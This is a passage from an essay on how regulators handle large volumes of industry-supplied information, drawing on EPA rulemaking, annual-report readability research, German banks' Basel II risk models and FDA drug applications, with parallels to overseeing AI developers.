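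Learner supports the advocates and the funding, and notes that Michigan and Wisconsin have long paid the legal and expert costs of consumer and environmental groups in utility cases. He also reports that makers of pollution-control equipment have joined environmental groups in arguing for stricter mercury limits on coal plants, so some of the rivalry that Wagner wants already exists. He is more doubtful about the new standard for courts, because judges would need a way to measure imbalance and Congress might never pass the necessary law. He rejects the isolated drafting team because he thinks it would probably break open-government laws and doubts that truly neutral experts exist.

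Wagner also proposes filters on what participants submit, which she says should make communication more efficient without blocking it. She leaves the question of how strict they should be to experiment. A simple page limit could easily exclude useful evidence, especially if courts kept refusing to hear objections that nobody had raised in detail. Suppose a company has 12 objections to a proposal and needs ten pages of test data to document each one. Under a 50-page limit, it would have to drop seven of them and could not raise those seven in court later, even if one of them was correct.

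Agencies also have reason not to discourage comments from people who know things their officials do not. Garbow and McDermott (2014), in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, written when both were senior EPA lawyers, report that the agency receives millions of comments a year and stress the value of informed comments from people who know a particular situation. A limit that applied only to a summary would exclude less of this knowledge. A company could attach as much data as it liked, and the courts would still hear any objection identified in the summary. The agency would still have to check the data behind each objection, but it could use the summary to find the relevant data.

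### Who supplies the material for AI rules

Officials who write rules for AI depend on developers in much the same way, because they need to know how companies train and test their models, and the companies hold most of that information. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how industry might capture it. Nine mentioned information management as a channel of influence, compared with 15 who mentioned agenda-setting and 13 who mentioned advocacy. These figures show what worried the experts, but not how often companies use each method or whether it works.

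Industry had extra access to the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2024 and 2025, as it did in the EPA's early contacts. Nearly 1,000 participants could take part, but the European Commission also invited the model developers to separate workshops with the drafting chairs. The Commission had a reasonable argument for this, since the developers would have to follow the code, but the EPA could have said the same about petrochemical companies. Unequal access does not show what the developers asked for or what they got.

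The sheer volume of comments matters less when officials do not have to answer them. In 2025 the White House received more than 10,000 comments on its plan for AI policy, but the plan was not a binding rule, so the government had no duty to respond to each objection. A US agency that issued binding rules on AI through the usual process would have that duty, and the courts would give developers the same reasons to submit everything they had.

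AI also attracts far more public attention than storage tanks. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 air-pollution rules individually, and public-interest groups filed an average of nearly ten comments on those 12, compared with 1.35 on the rest. Groups that follow AI may therefore find it easier to raise money and stay involved, at least in disputes that a newspaper can explain. But a technical annex on how to run a safety test may get as little attention as the inspection of a tank seal.

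The comparison is weaker for an auditor who examines a single developer's system, because the auditor does not have to answer every page and can usually ask for a better summary. But the EPA was left with one side's material only after the other side dropped out, while an AI audit may have no opposing group at all, so the auditor may have only the developer's material from the start.

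## Company annual reports and whether length hides bad news

Wagner and colleagues could count the comments on an air-pollution rule, but they could not tell from the counts whether the extra material hid anything. Financial researchers are better placed to test this. US companies with publicly traded shares file an annual report called a Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which puts it online. Researchers can compare the report with the company's later profits and share price, which give some idea of what readers should have noticed. A 10-K contains audited accounts with detailed notes, a list of risks, an account of lawsuits, and a section called management's discussion and analysis, where managers have the most freedom over what they write.

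### Why the reports grew

The average 10-K grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The Trusted Professional's *10-Ks Reaching Novel Length*. General Electric's report for 2014 ran to 103,484 words, longer than *The Hobbit*. Researchers get different totals depending on which parts of the file they count, but they agree that the reports have grown longer. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) puts the median at 23,000 words in 1996 and nearly 50,000 in 2013.

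Dyer and colleagues sorted the text of 75,991 reports into 150 topics, using software that groups words that tend to occur together. Three topics accounted for virtually all the growth in length: estimates of what assets are worth, controls against errors in the accounts, and risks to the business. The text on each of the three expanded sharply in the year a new rule on it took effect. Lawsuits, globalisation and more complicated businesses explained little of the trend. Companies to which the new rules were less relevant also wrote more, often by adding standard wording and repetition. Much of the extra length therefore looks like inadvertent opacity that regulators helped to cause, and a company padding its report on purpose would have been hard to pick out.

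The law professor Troy Paredes argued in *Blinded by the Light* (2003) that US securities law neglects readers' limits. Disclosure works only if companies release information and readers use it well, but the law concentrates on the release. Paredes drew on Herbert Simon, who showed that people have limited capacity to process information and settle for a good-enough answer when a task is complicated. As the amount of information grows, people switch to simpler, less accurate ways of deciding, so they can make a worse decision than they would have made with less to read.

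This implies that the law might work better if it required less disclosure. Paredes proposed this tentatively, because he did not know whether investors were overloaded or whether professional analysts could sort the material for everyone else. It was also unclear what to cut, since different readers use different items. His argument was still influential. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Technology Solve Information Overload and Complexity in Securities Disclosure?* (2017) lists a former SEC chair, two other commissioners and members of Congress among those who cited overload as a reason to rethink the rules.

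### Measuring difficulty

Nobody can ask volunteers to read 50,000 annual reports, so researchers estimate difficulty with formulas. The most popular is the Fog index, which Robert Gunning devised:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

A complex word is any word of three or more syllables. The score is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs to understand the text on first reading. On the usual scale, 12 to 14 is ideal and 18 or more is unreadable.

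The sentence "Management believes that the company will have enough cash to fund its operations next year" has 15 words, and three of them ("management", "company" and "operations") are complex, which is 20%. Its score is 0.4 × (15 + 20) = 14. The sentence "We believe that the firm will have enough cash to fund its work next year" also has 15 words but no complex ones, so it scores 0.4 × 15 = 6. Few investors would notice much difference between them. The index can also give a low score to a sentence that is hard to understand. "We mark the swap book to model, net of a haircut" scores only 4.4, but a reader has to know banking jargon to understand that the firm values certain contracts with its own model and then deducts a safety margin.

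*Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) argues that the Fog index is unsuitable for financial documents. Ordinary business words such as "company" dominate its count of complex words, and sentence length is a reasonable measure but hard to calculate accurately in these files. Loughran and McDonald recommend using the size of the whole file instead. In their summary of the research, they report that after companies filed larger 10-Ks, share prices were more volatile, analysts disagreed more, and earnings differed more from expectations.

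File size is easy to measure, but it includes exhibits and graphics, so attaching a long contract increases it without making the report any harder to follow. It also doesn't show how much of a report is necessary detail and how much is padding. A later survey, *Textual Analysis in Finance* (Loughran and McDonald, 2021), suggests that researchers should try to measure complexity rather than readability.

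### Bad years and lucky years

Share prices may not fully reflect information that is hard to extract, so managers with bad news have a reason to make their reports harder to read. Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, tested whether they do, measuring reading difficulty by the Fog index and word count. Earlier studies had seldom covered more than 100 companies. Li's 2006 draft covers 55,719 reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Their average Fog score was 19.4, compared with 15.2 for Wall Street Journal editorials.

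Li looked at current profit and at its persistence, meaning how much of an extra dollar of profit a company can expect to earn again in a later year. The draft gives these differences after adjusting for company size, industry and other factors:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Fog score of loss-making companies, compared with profitable ones | 0.16 higher |
| Length of loss-making companies' reports, compared with profitable ones | about 20% longer |
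| Fog score when earnings are 11% of assets, compared with zero | 0.05 lower |
| Persistence of profit after one year, when Fog is 20.2 rather than 18.4 | 0.05 lower |
| Persistence of profit after two years, when Fog is 20.2 rather than 18.4 | 0.07 lower |

Li describes the differences between loss-making and profitable companies as small, which is fair for the Fog scores. But Li measured length on a logarithmic scale, which makes the difference in length look smaller than it is. The 20% difference is about 4,700 words in a report of median length.

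The results on whether profits last are more suggestive of concealment. Among profitable companies, those with harder-to-read reports saw about five cents less of each extra dollar of profit carry over into the next year, on average. This is about as large as the effect of accruals, the gap between reported profit and cash received, which accountants already treat as a warning sign. Some managers may have used difficult language to hide that a good year was due to luck. The link was also stronger in companies whose executives held more unexercised share options and so had more to gain from a high share price.

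But other results in the draft do not fit this explanation. Managers should be just as keen to disguise a lasting loss, yet Li found little evidence that difficult reports were associated with lasting losses. Companies with difficult reports also did not have lower share returns over the next four years, so investors seem to have allowed for the difficulty. Li describes the benefit to managers of writing difficult reports as a puzzle.

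### The innocent explanation

Bad news may take longer to explain than good news. A company that has closed two factories and lost a lawsuit has more to tell its shareholders than one that sold the same product at a higher price. Li adjusted for mergers, unusual charges and volatile earnings, but accepted that the study could not prove why the reports were harder to read. A long 10-K often serves an honest purpose, unlike the long reports in the laboratory experiment. Aghamolla and Smith found complex reports from companies with very good news as well.

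*The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures* (Siano and Wysocki, 2019) offers another possible explanation for the link between profit and readability. Earlier researchers had deleted the numbers from reports before measuring the text, but sentences with more numbers tend to use simpler words. This was true of management's discussion in company reports and also of Wall Street Journal articles, whose writers had no poor results to hide. Once Siano and Wysocki accounted for how many numbers a report contained, most of the link between profit and readability disappeared.

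This weakens the case that managers choose difficult words to hide a bad year, but they could still be vague by leaving out numbers. Siano and Wysocki acknowledge that they cannot tell whether numbers make the prose simpler or whether both reflect what managers want to disclose. They also re-examined the weaker of Li's two main results, on current profit, rather than the one on persistence.

Some newer evidence supports the other side. *The information content of 10-K file size change* separates the growth in a company's 10-K file that its business can explain from the growth that it cannot. The unexplained growth helped predict later share returns, which is consistent with managers using extra length to obscure bad news. But "unexplained" only means that the researchers' measures of the business did not account for the growth.

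### Separating information from obfuscation

Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to estimate how much of a company's difficult language is informative. They studied earnings calls, the quarterly phone calls in which managers present results and answer analysts' questions. Both sides discuss the same business, but the analysts have little reason to obscure it. If they too use long words and sentences, the subject is probably complicated.

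Bushee and colleagues therefore used the analysts' language, together with other measures of how complex the business was, as a benchmark. If the benchmark could explain some of the complexity in managers' language, they treated that part as information and the rest as obfuscation. For example, if managers at two companies both speak at a Fog score of 18, but the benchmark predicts 17 for the first company and 13 for the second, they would count one point as obfuscation at the first and five at the second.

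They then compared each part with information asymmetry, which is high when some investors know much more about a company than others. This makes the less-informed investors wary of trading, so even a small purchase or sale can move the price. The informative part of complexity was associated with lower asymmetry and the obfuscating part with higher asymmetry. Arnold (2018), summarizing the study, reports that it covered 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011, and that obfuscation at its median level reduced liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, by as much as 12%. Poorly performing companies used both kinds of complexity, which suggests that the suspicious and innocent explanations of Li's results can both be right.

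The word "obfuscation" implies more about motive than the method can detect. A manager who rambles or repeats last quarter's script would also get a high score. The benchmark can also understate obfuscation if analysts pick up the managers' jargon, because deliberate complexity would then count as information.

To use this method, someone overseeing AI would need an account to compare with the developer's documents, written by someone else who understood the model and had no reason to complicate the explanation. An independent evaluator's report might serve, if the developer had given the evaluator enough access.

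### The changed sentence

Readers can also miss bad news in plain language if they do not compare it with what the company wrote the year before. In its report for 2008, the medical company Baxter warned of possible "additional charges" related to Colleague, a pump that delivers drugs and food into the bloodstream. In the next report, published in February 2010, the warning became "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and Baxter named the pump nearly three times as often.

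The share price barely moved at first. In late April the New York Times reported that the Food and Drug Administration was tightening its rules on such pumps, and ten days later it reported that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. Baxter's shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around these articles.

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) uses Baxter to illustrate a pattern across US public companies from 1995 to 2014. Baxter's annual report warned of trouble, though not of the recall itself, and a reader could find the warning by comparing the report with the previous year's. Each investor had to do this separately. Nothing suggests that Baxter meant to hide the change, which made its warning stronger.

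Cohen and colleagues scored how similar each report was to the one from the previous year. One measure divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" score 0.83 because they share five of six words. "We expect weakness in sales" scores 0.25 against the first sentence because they share only two of eight.

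The researchers then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies that changed their reports least and betting against those that changed them most. The strategy earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard measures of risk would predict. For changes in the risk section alone, the figure was as high as 1.88 points a month, or more than 22% a year. Share prices hardly reacted when companies filed the reports, but moved later, when the news itself came out.

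About 86% of the changes were negative in tone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out. A company therefore has a strong legal reason to add a warning to its report, but much less reason to draw attention to that warning.

The later price movements were weaker when more investors had downloaded the current and previous reports together. Investors also did better when phrases such as "compared to last year" in the text made the comparison easier. Companies already print earlier years' figures beside the current ones, but not the earlier text.

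These results are compatible with Li's, which showed no effect on later returns. Investors may allow for a company's reports always being difficult, yet overlook a new sentence in a familiar paragraph. An investor who spots the sentence and sells can move the price, which alerts others. AI regulators have no such market to correct them when they miss a change in a developer's file.

### Writing for machine readers

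Many investors now use software to read filings, and companies have adapted to it. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that companies with more machine readers avoid words that algorithms count as negative. The test used a list of negative financial words that Loughran and McDonald published in 2011. After its publication, companies with many machine readers cut back on the listed words relative to other companies. They did not cut back to the same extent on words that only older dictionaries, made for human readers, classed as negative.

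In the published version, Cao and colleagues report more evidence from after 2018, when the language model BERT became available. Companies that needed to raise money from investors responded more strongly, as did those facing less risk of a lawsuit. They also made their filings easier for software to process, which helps honest readers.

This is better evidence of intent than a correlation between Fog scores and profits, because companies changed their wording after the scoring method became public, and those with the most to gain changed it most. It shows that managers adjusted their tone, but not that they concealed facts, since a company can avoid a listed word and still report the same loss. If a regulator screened AI documentation with software, developers would have a similar incentive to adjust their wording once they learned what the software flagged.

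Language models might also measure padding directly, by showing how much shorter a report could be. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), since withdrawn, used ChatGPT to summarise company disclosures, proposed a measure of "bloat", and reported that bloated disclosures went with less efficient share prices and greater information asymmetry. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev withdrew the paper in October 2025, because one of them had tried to replicate its key results independently and the new analyses did not support them. The paper is therefore no evidence that bloat harms investors, or that a language model can measure it. A model might also cut words that matter. If it had shortened Baxter's warning to "further charges are possible", it would have removed the word "substantial", which was part of the news.

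### Plain English, tagged data and shorter forms

In 1998 the SEC adopted a plain-English rule for prospectuses, the documents that companies issue when they sell shares or bonds to the public. The cover pages, summary and risk section had to use short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, without legal jargon or double negatives. The rule did not apply directly to annual reports, but Li found that their median Fog score dropped in the years after 1999, mainly because management's discussion became easier to read. Scores then rose steeply after 2002 and ended higher than before the rule, possibly because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting law that Congress passed that year. The reports got longer throughout.

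Clearer writing may still help the people the rule was meant for. *Measuring Readability in Financial Text* (Loughran, 2010) used a measure based on the SEC's plain-English guidance and found that small investors traded more when 10-Ks were more readable. The companies with more readable 10-Ks also tended to be better governed, so the writing may not have been what attracted investors. Loughran and McDonald later advised the SEC to worry less about style, which hardly differs from one 10-K to another, and to encourage shorter reports, though they did not think a simple page limit was a reasonable way to do it.

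The SEC also requires companies to attach machine-readable labels (XBRL tags) to the figures in their accounts, so software can extract a company's debt or revenue without searching the text. Tags make figures easier to find, but they do not reduce the number a reader has to understand. Siano and Wysocki describe research by Hoitash and Hoitash that used the number of tagged items to measure how hard a company's accounts are to process. Tags would not have helped with Baxter either, because the important change was in a sentence.

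Another remedy is to require companies to disclose less. The SEC began a review of excessive and redundant disclosure in 2013, and *Information Overload and Mandatory Securities Regulation Disclosure* (Paredes, 2015) urged the agency to turn that review into reform. Paredes had originally wanted more research on how investors use information before any major reform. In January 2026, Paul Atkins, who became SEC chair in 2025, announced a review of Regulation S-K, the main set of rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. *SEC Chairman Announces Comprehensive Review of Regulation S-K* (Kaufman, 2026) summarises his argument that the rules have expanded so much since 1982 that reports often include large amounts of information that may not matter to a reasonable investor. According to *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (Jones Day, 2026), the agency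 asked for specific cuts and for data on the cost of compliance.

The SEC then proposed in May to let companies report earnings twice a year instead of four times, as CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026) explains. In November it proposed to reduce the tables on executive pay and focus on the chief executive and the head of finance. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing pay rules remain in force, and that if the SEC adopts the new ones in 2027, most companies could first use them in 2028. It is too early to measure how these proposals affect readers.

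Requiring fewer documents does not always make the remaining ones easier to use. *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals* (Beyoud, 2026) reported that in September the SEC also proposed to abolish the separate annual report to shareholders, or "glossy report". The agency reasoned that the 10-K already contains the financial information. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* objects that the separate report is easier to find and usually easier to read.

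Deciding whether to cut the risk section is harder. Dyer and colleagues found that risk disclosures were one of the three main sources of growth in 10-K length and contained a lot of standard wording, but Cohen and colleagues found the most informative changes there. Cutting the section would shorten the 10-K but could remove the next warning like Baxter's. The SEC could instead require companies to file a copy that marks every change since the previous year, which an ordinary word processor can produce. Readers would still have to sort trivial edits from important ones, and the average number of changes per report rose more than twelvefold over the period Cohen and colleagues studied. A marked copy would also help an AI overseer when a developer revises the documentation for an existing system, but it would help much less when a new model comes with a newly written report.

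## Bank risk models that supervisors could not check

Unlike investors reading an annual report, bank supervisors can demand the data behind a bank's figures, and under the international rules known as Basel II they could refuse to approve the models that produced those figures. Even so, the approved models of German banks underestimated how many borrowers would default, especially where a low estimate most reduced the capital a bank had to hold.

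### Why regulators let banks measure their own risk

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders rather than depositors or lenders. It absorbs losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans. Banks tend to hold less capital than society would like, because governments insure deposits and may rescue a failing bank. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

The first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups and gave each a fixed risk weight between 0 and 100%. Banks needed capital worth 8% of their weighted assets. Loans to safer and riskier companies had the same weight, but riskier companies paid more interest. A bank could therefore earn more by choosing riskier loans within a group, without needing more capital.

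Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, tied capital more closely to the risk of each loan. Most banks stayed on a "standard approach" with fixed weights, but the largest could apply to use their own models. These models estimate the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to meet its debts within the next year. An official formula converts the estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version of the rules, banks also estimate other quantities, such as their loss if the borrower defaults.

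Suppose a bank lends a company €10 million without collateral. The capital it needs is €10 million × the risk weight × 8%:

| Method | Probability of default | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard approach | not used | 100% | €800,000 |
| Internal model | 0.54% | about 76% | €608,000 |
| Internal model | 0.38% | about 65% | €520,000 |
| Internal model | 0.06% | about 24% | €192,000 |

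Lowering the estimate from 0.54% to 0.38% means predicting 16 fewer defaults a year among 10,000 such companies, and it reduces the capital required for this one loan by €88,000. Required capital changes most sharply with the estimate when borrowers are safe, so the same 0.16 percentage point reduction for a company with a 5% chance of default would save much less.

### German loans under both sets of rules

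Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' estimates with what happened to the borrowers. They used data for 2008 to 2012 from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 had opted for internal models, and these banks accounted for about half of the loans.

A bank could not switch all its loans at once. Supervisors examined the models one portfolio at a time and withheld approval until satisfied, so for several years the same bank had some loans under each approach. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates in the approved portfolios affected its capital requirement.

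| Loans from the 45 banks | Standard approach | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

In every year, more borrowers in the model-based portfolios defaulted than the banks had predicted. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues put the gap between actual and predicted default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For loans under the standard approach, the banks' predictions were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

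The two portfolios might have contained different kinds of borrower, so the researchers also looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan under each approach. A company that defaults on one loan is normally treated as in default on all of them, so both banks were estimating the same probability. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement.

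The gap was widest among the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of model-based loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default, and 0.53% did. Honest error would explain some of this gap, because borrowers whose risk a bank underestimated are more likely to fall into the lowest group. But honest errors in both directions would also make the estimates in the highest group too high. Banks instead underestimated defaults there too, by a factor of 1.2.

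Behn and colleagues calculated that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans. About €24 billion of this comes from the lowest group, so the total probably overstates the bias somewhat.

### Did the banks know?

Banks charged more interest on the loans they had reported as safer, even when lending to the same company in the same period. A bank that believed its own low risk estimate would normally charge less. The higher rates are the best evidence that somebody at the bank recognised the risk. However, the register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayments and company accounts for a small subset of the loans. Rates can also differ for reasons other than risk.

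Banks with a stronger incentive to underreport risk also appear to have done so more. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities of default for the same company, as did banks that depended more on income from lending. Larger banks, however, underreported less.

The banks do not seem to have lowered their existing estimates, since a loan's estimated probability of default did not change significantly when it moved to the model-based approach. The underestimation was worse for loans granted after the reform, where a supervisor had no earlier figure to compare. This may be because bank staff stopped recording unfavourable impressions that are hard to verify. A loan officer who distrusted a company's managers could charge a higher rate and leave the doubt out of the risk rating. Nobody would have had to tamper with the model, and the people who filed the bank's capital figures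 might not have known about the omission.

Two innocent explanations are also possible. The bank whose model gives a company the lowest risk estimate may win its business, and the register shows only that bank's estimate. This would make the recorded estimates too low without any intent to deceive, but it does not explain the higher interest rates. The approved models may also have been too rigid, since banks needed permission to change them but could adjust interest rates freely as they learned more about a borrower. But the gap between reported risk and actual losses was wider under the advanced version of the rules, which gave banks more freedom, although the sample was too small for a full statistical test.

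Behn and colleagues say they are not alleging fraud. Their evidence suggests more strongly that banks were trying to reduce capital than that they were trying to confuse supervisors. The rules themselves were complex, and banks took advantage of the discretion this gave them.

### Why supervisors missed it

The banks had reported their estimates, and the central bank's register recorded the defaults. The authorities could therefore have found the decisive fact, but only by combining the records of many banks. Supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time, and many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

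A single portfolio may contain too few defaults to expose a biased model. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers and estimates that each has a 0.38% chance of defaulting in a given year, when the true figure is 0.54%. The model predicts 3.8 defaults a year, and the true average is 5.4. If five borrowers default in a year, the supervisor has little reason to object, because an accurate estimate of 0.38% would produce five or more defaults in about one year out of three. This calculation assumes the defaults are independent. In practice a recession causes many at once, so the supervisor would need even more years of data to detect the bias.

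Supervisors also did not see the interest rates on individual loans, so they could not have used them for comparison, however much effort went into the model's documentation.

### Approving an argument rather than admitting confusion

Supervisors may also have approved models they did not understand. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013), whose title borrows a term from the economist Martin Hellwig, presents a mathematical theory of how this could happen. In this theory, a single argument can be enough to win approval, whereas in Wagner's information capture readers give up because there is too much material.

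In the theory, a bank is either sound or weak, and only the bank knows which. It can pay for as many searches as it likes for evidence against stricter regulation, then show the supervisor one piece. A weak bank has to search longer to find favourable evidence. Some supervisors can follow any argument, while others are less sophisticated than the bank. Supervisors' future salaries depend on how skilled they appear.

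A skilled supervisor accepts only arguments above a certain level of complexity. These are harder to find, so more of the weak banks give up. Less skilled supervisors have to apply the same standard to hide their lack of skill. A bank can then present them with complex evidence that supports stricter regulation and hope that they cannot tell.

In Hakenes and Schnabel's numerical example, just over half of the arguments that meet the standard are too complex for the less skilled supervisor to understand. This share grows as the bank becomes more sophisticated, until the supervisor's decisions are hardly better than they would be without any argument.

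The theory assumes that the supervisor considers only one argument and has no expert to consult. It also assumes that supervisors want to appear skilled for the sake of their careers. If they did not, the less skilled ones would ask for simpler arguments and make equally good decisions.

The theory would be wrong about bank supervision if supervisors in secure jobs approved as many faulty models as those worried about promotion, or if supervisors often rejected models as incomprehensible without harming their careers. The German loan data contain nothing about individual supervisors, so they cannot show whether either is true. Behn and colleagues consider their results consistent with either capture or mere naivety among supervisors. Supervisors who were afraid to object would probably not have delayed approvals for so long, though a queue of applications caused some of the delays.

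### Simple rules and floors

Two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012), argued in *The dog and the frisbee* that regulators had responded to the financial crisis with more of the complexity that had failed to prevent it. They pointed out that dogs catch frisbees without knowing physics, and that people also handle many complex decisions with simple rules. In a passage quoted by Townhall, they said that asking regulators to prevent the next crisis with the existing methods was like asking a border collie to catch a frisbee by first applying Newton's law of gravity.

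The leverage ratio, one such simple rule, compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores risk weights, so a supervisor can check it without assessing a model. According to Hakenes and Schnabel, model-based rules had let some banks reduce this ratio to as little as 2%, at which point a 2% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the shareholders' money. In their later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) also favour such simpler frameworks, combined with strong capital requirements.

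The usual objection to a simple measure is that it ignores differences in risk. Under a leverage ratio alone, a bank with €100 billion of safe government bonds needs the same capital as one with €100 billion of loans to struggling companies. The first bank has a reason to sell its bonds and buy something riskier, much as banks chose riskier loans within each group under the 1988 rules. The German models also contained useful information. Those that supervisors approved were better than the unapproved ones at identifying which borrowers would default, even though their estimates were too low overall.

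A floor on model-based capital keeps some of this information while limiting how much a bank can gain from optimistic estimates. The Basel III reforms of 2017 introduced a floor of 72.5% of the requirement under the standard approach. It applies to the bank's total requirement, but if it applied to the €10 million loan alone, the bank would need at least €580,000 in capital, however low its estimate. Once a bank reaches the floor, a lower estimate does not reduce its requirement, but the bank also loses the incentive to choose safer borrowers within a group.

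Large US banks already face a stricter limit because they must calculate their capital requirements under both the model-based and standardised approaches and meet the higher one (Fox Rothschild, *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*). In 2026 regulators proposed abolishing the model-based "advanced approaches" and using a single set of standardised requirements (Holland & Knight, 2026). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), published a few days before the scheduled vote, reported that the Federal Reserve's board would vote on the final rules on 10 December.

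### Making someone challenge the model

Another remedy is to keep the models and have competent people look for faults in them. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. This approach leaves the supervisor with much of the work of analyzing the models.

US guidance makes banks do more of the checking themselves. In 2011 the Federal Reserve told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. These reviewers need technical skill, enough influence and the right incentives, so someone whose bonus depends on the model's approval would not qualify, even if they understand the mathematics.

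On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and describes three parts of validation. Reviewers assess whether the model's design makes sense, compare its output with real outcomes, and monitor whether it keeps working as conditions change. The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

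The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including these systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

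### When there are no defaults to count

An AI developer that assesses its own model is in a similar position to a bank that estimates its own risk under Basel II, if a lower estimate means fewer safeguards or an earlier release. But the AI developer's overseer has less evidence to check the estimate against. Some borrowers default every year, and after enough years a bank's supervisor can compare the defaults with the bank's estimates and detect a biased risk model. Some claims about AI systems are equally testable, such as how often a model gives a wrong answer to a common question. But many safety claims concern events that are rare or have never happened, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

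Passing many tests provides limited reassurance about rare failures. If a model completes 1,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million similar uses a day, that would allow up to 3,000 dangerous failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is hard to establish for a new system.

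The German researchers could also compare two banks' estimates for the same company, while an AI overseer may have only the developer's estimate. The interest rates suggest that an overseer could instead compare a developer's safety claims with decisions in which the developer has its own reasons to be accurate, such as the limits it places on its staff's use of a new model. If the developer tells a regulator that a model is low-risk but does not let it run unsupervised on the company's own computers, the regulator has reason to ask why. The developer may have a good reason, such as protecting trade secrets. The regulator would also have to know about the restriction, and the developer holds that record too.

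## Drug applications and a regulator that sets the format

German bank supervisors approved risk models without seeing the interest rates that might have exposed the models' errors. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company that wants to sell a new drug to submit data on individual patients along with its own conclusions, all in an order the agency sets. The file is far longer than anything an AI developer publishes about a model, yet FDA reviewers usually finish reviewing it in about a year.

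### Half a million pages

The Scientist's *E-File the FDA* describes paper applications of 100,000 pages that arrived in four 48-foot trucks, presumably in many copies, since one copy would fit in a van. It also describes a start-up that planned to send its whole application for a hepatitis B drug on two CD-ROMs. Applications have since grown, and the data that companies submit often exceed 500,000 pages, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Meet Elsa* (2025). At a page a minute, one person would need more than four working years to read that much.

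Page counts mean less now that so much of an application is data, such as tables of blood-pressure readings, which nobody reads page by page. FDA's *Submission Times* gives the sizes of 3,365 electronic submissions in one category. About 98% were under a gigabyte, probably because most were amendments or letters rather than whole applications. The largest was 66.5 gigabytes, which would come to 33 million pages at the rate Newsday used for Goldman Sachs's files.

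The applicant does much of the sorting, so each reviewer doesn't have to repeat it. In 2014 the FDA estimated that each company spent 1,921 hours on the filing itself, according to RAPS (2014), a professional society for people who deal with drug regulators. That is about a year's work for one employee.

### From a 30-page overview to a single patient

By the time a company finishes its trials of a drug for high blood pressure, it has usually met FDA staff several times to discuss what the trials should measure and what the application should contain. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* (a new drug application) require an index, a summary, separate technical sections for different specialists, tables of patient data, and some of the case report forms on which doctors record what happens to each patient. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the company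 must report all its investigations of the drug, so it cannot legally leave out a trial that went badly.

The company arranges the material according to the Common Technical Document, a format that regulators and drug makers from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed in 2000. It has five parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Forms, the proposed label and other documents specific to one country |
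| 2 | Overviews and summaries of parts 3 to 5 |
| 3 | How the company makes the drug and checks its quality |
| 4 | Laboratory and animal studies |
| 5 | Reports of trials in people |

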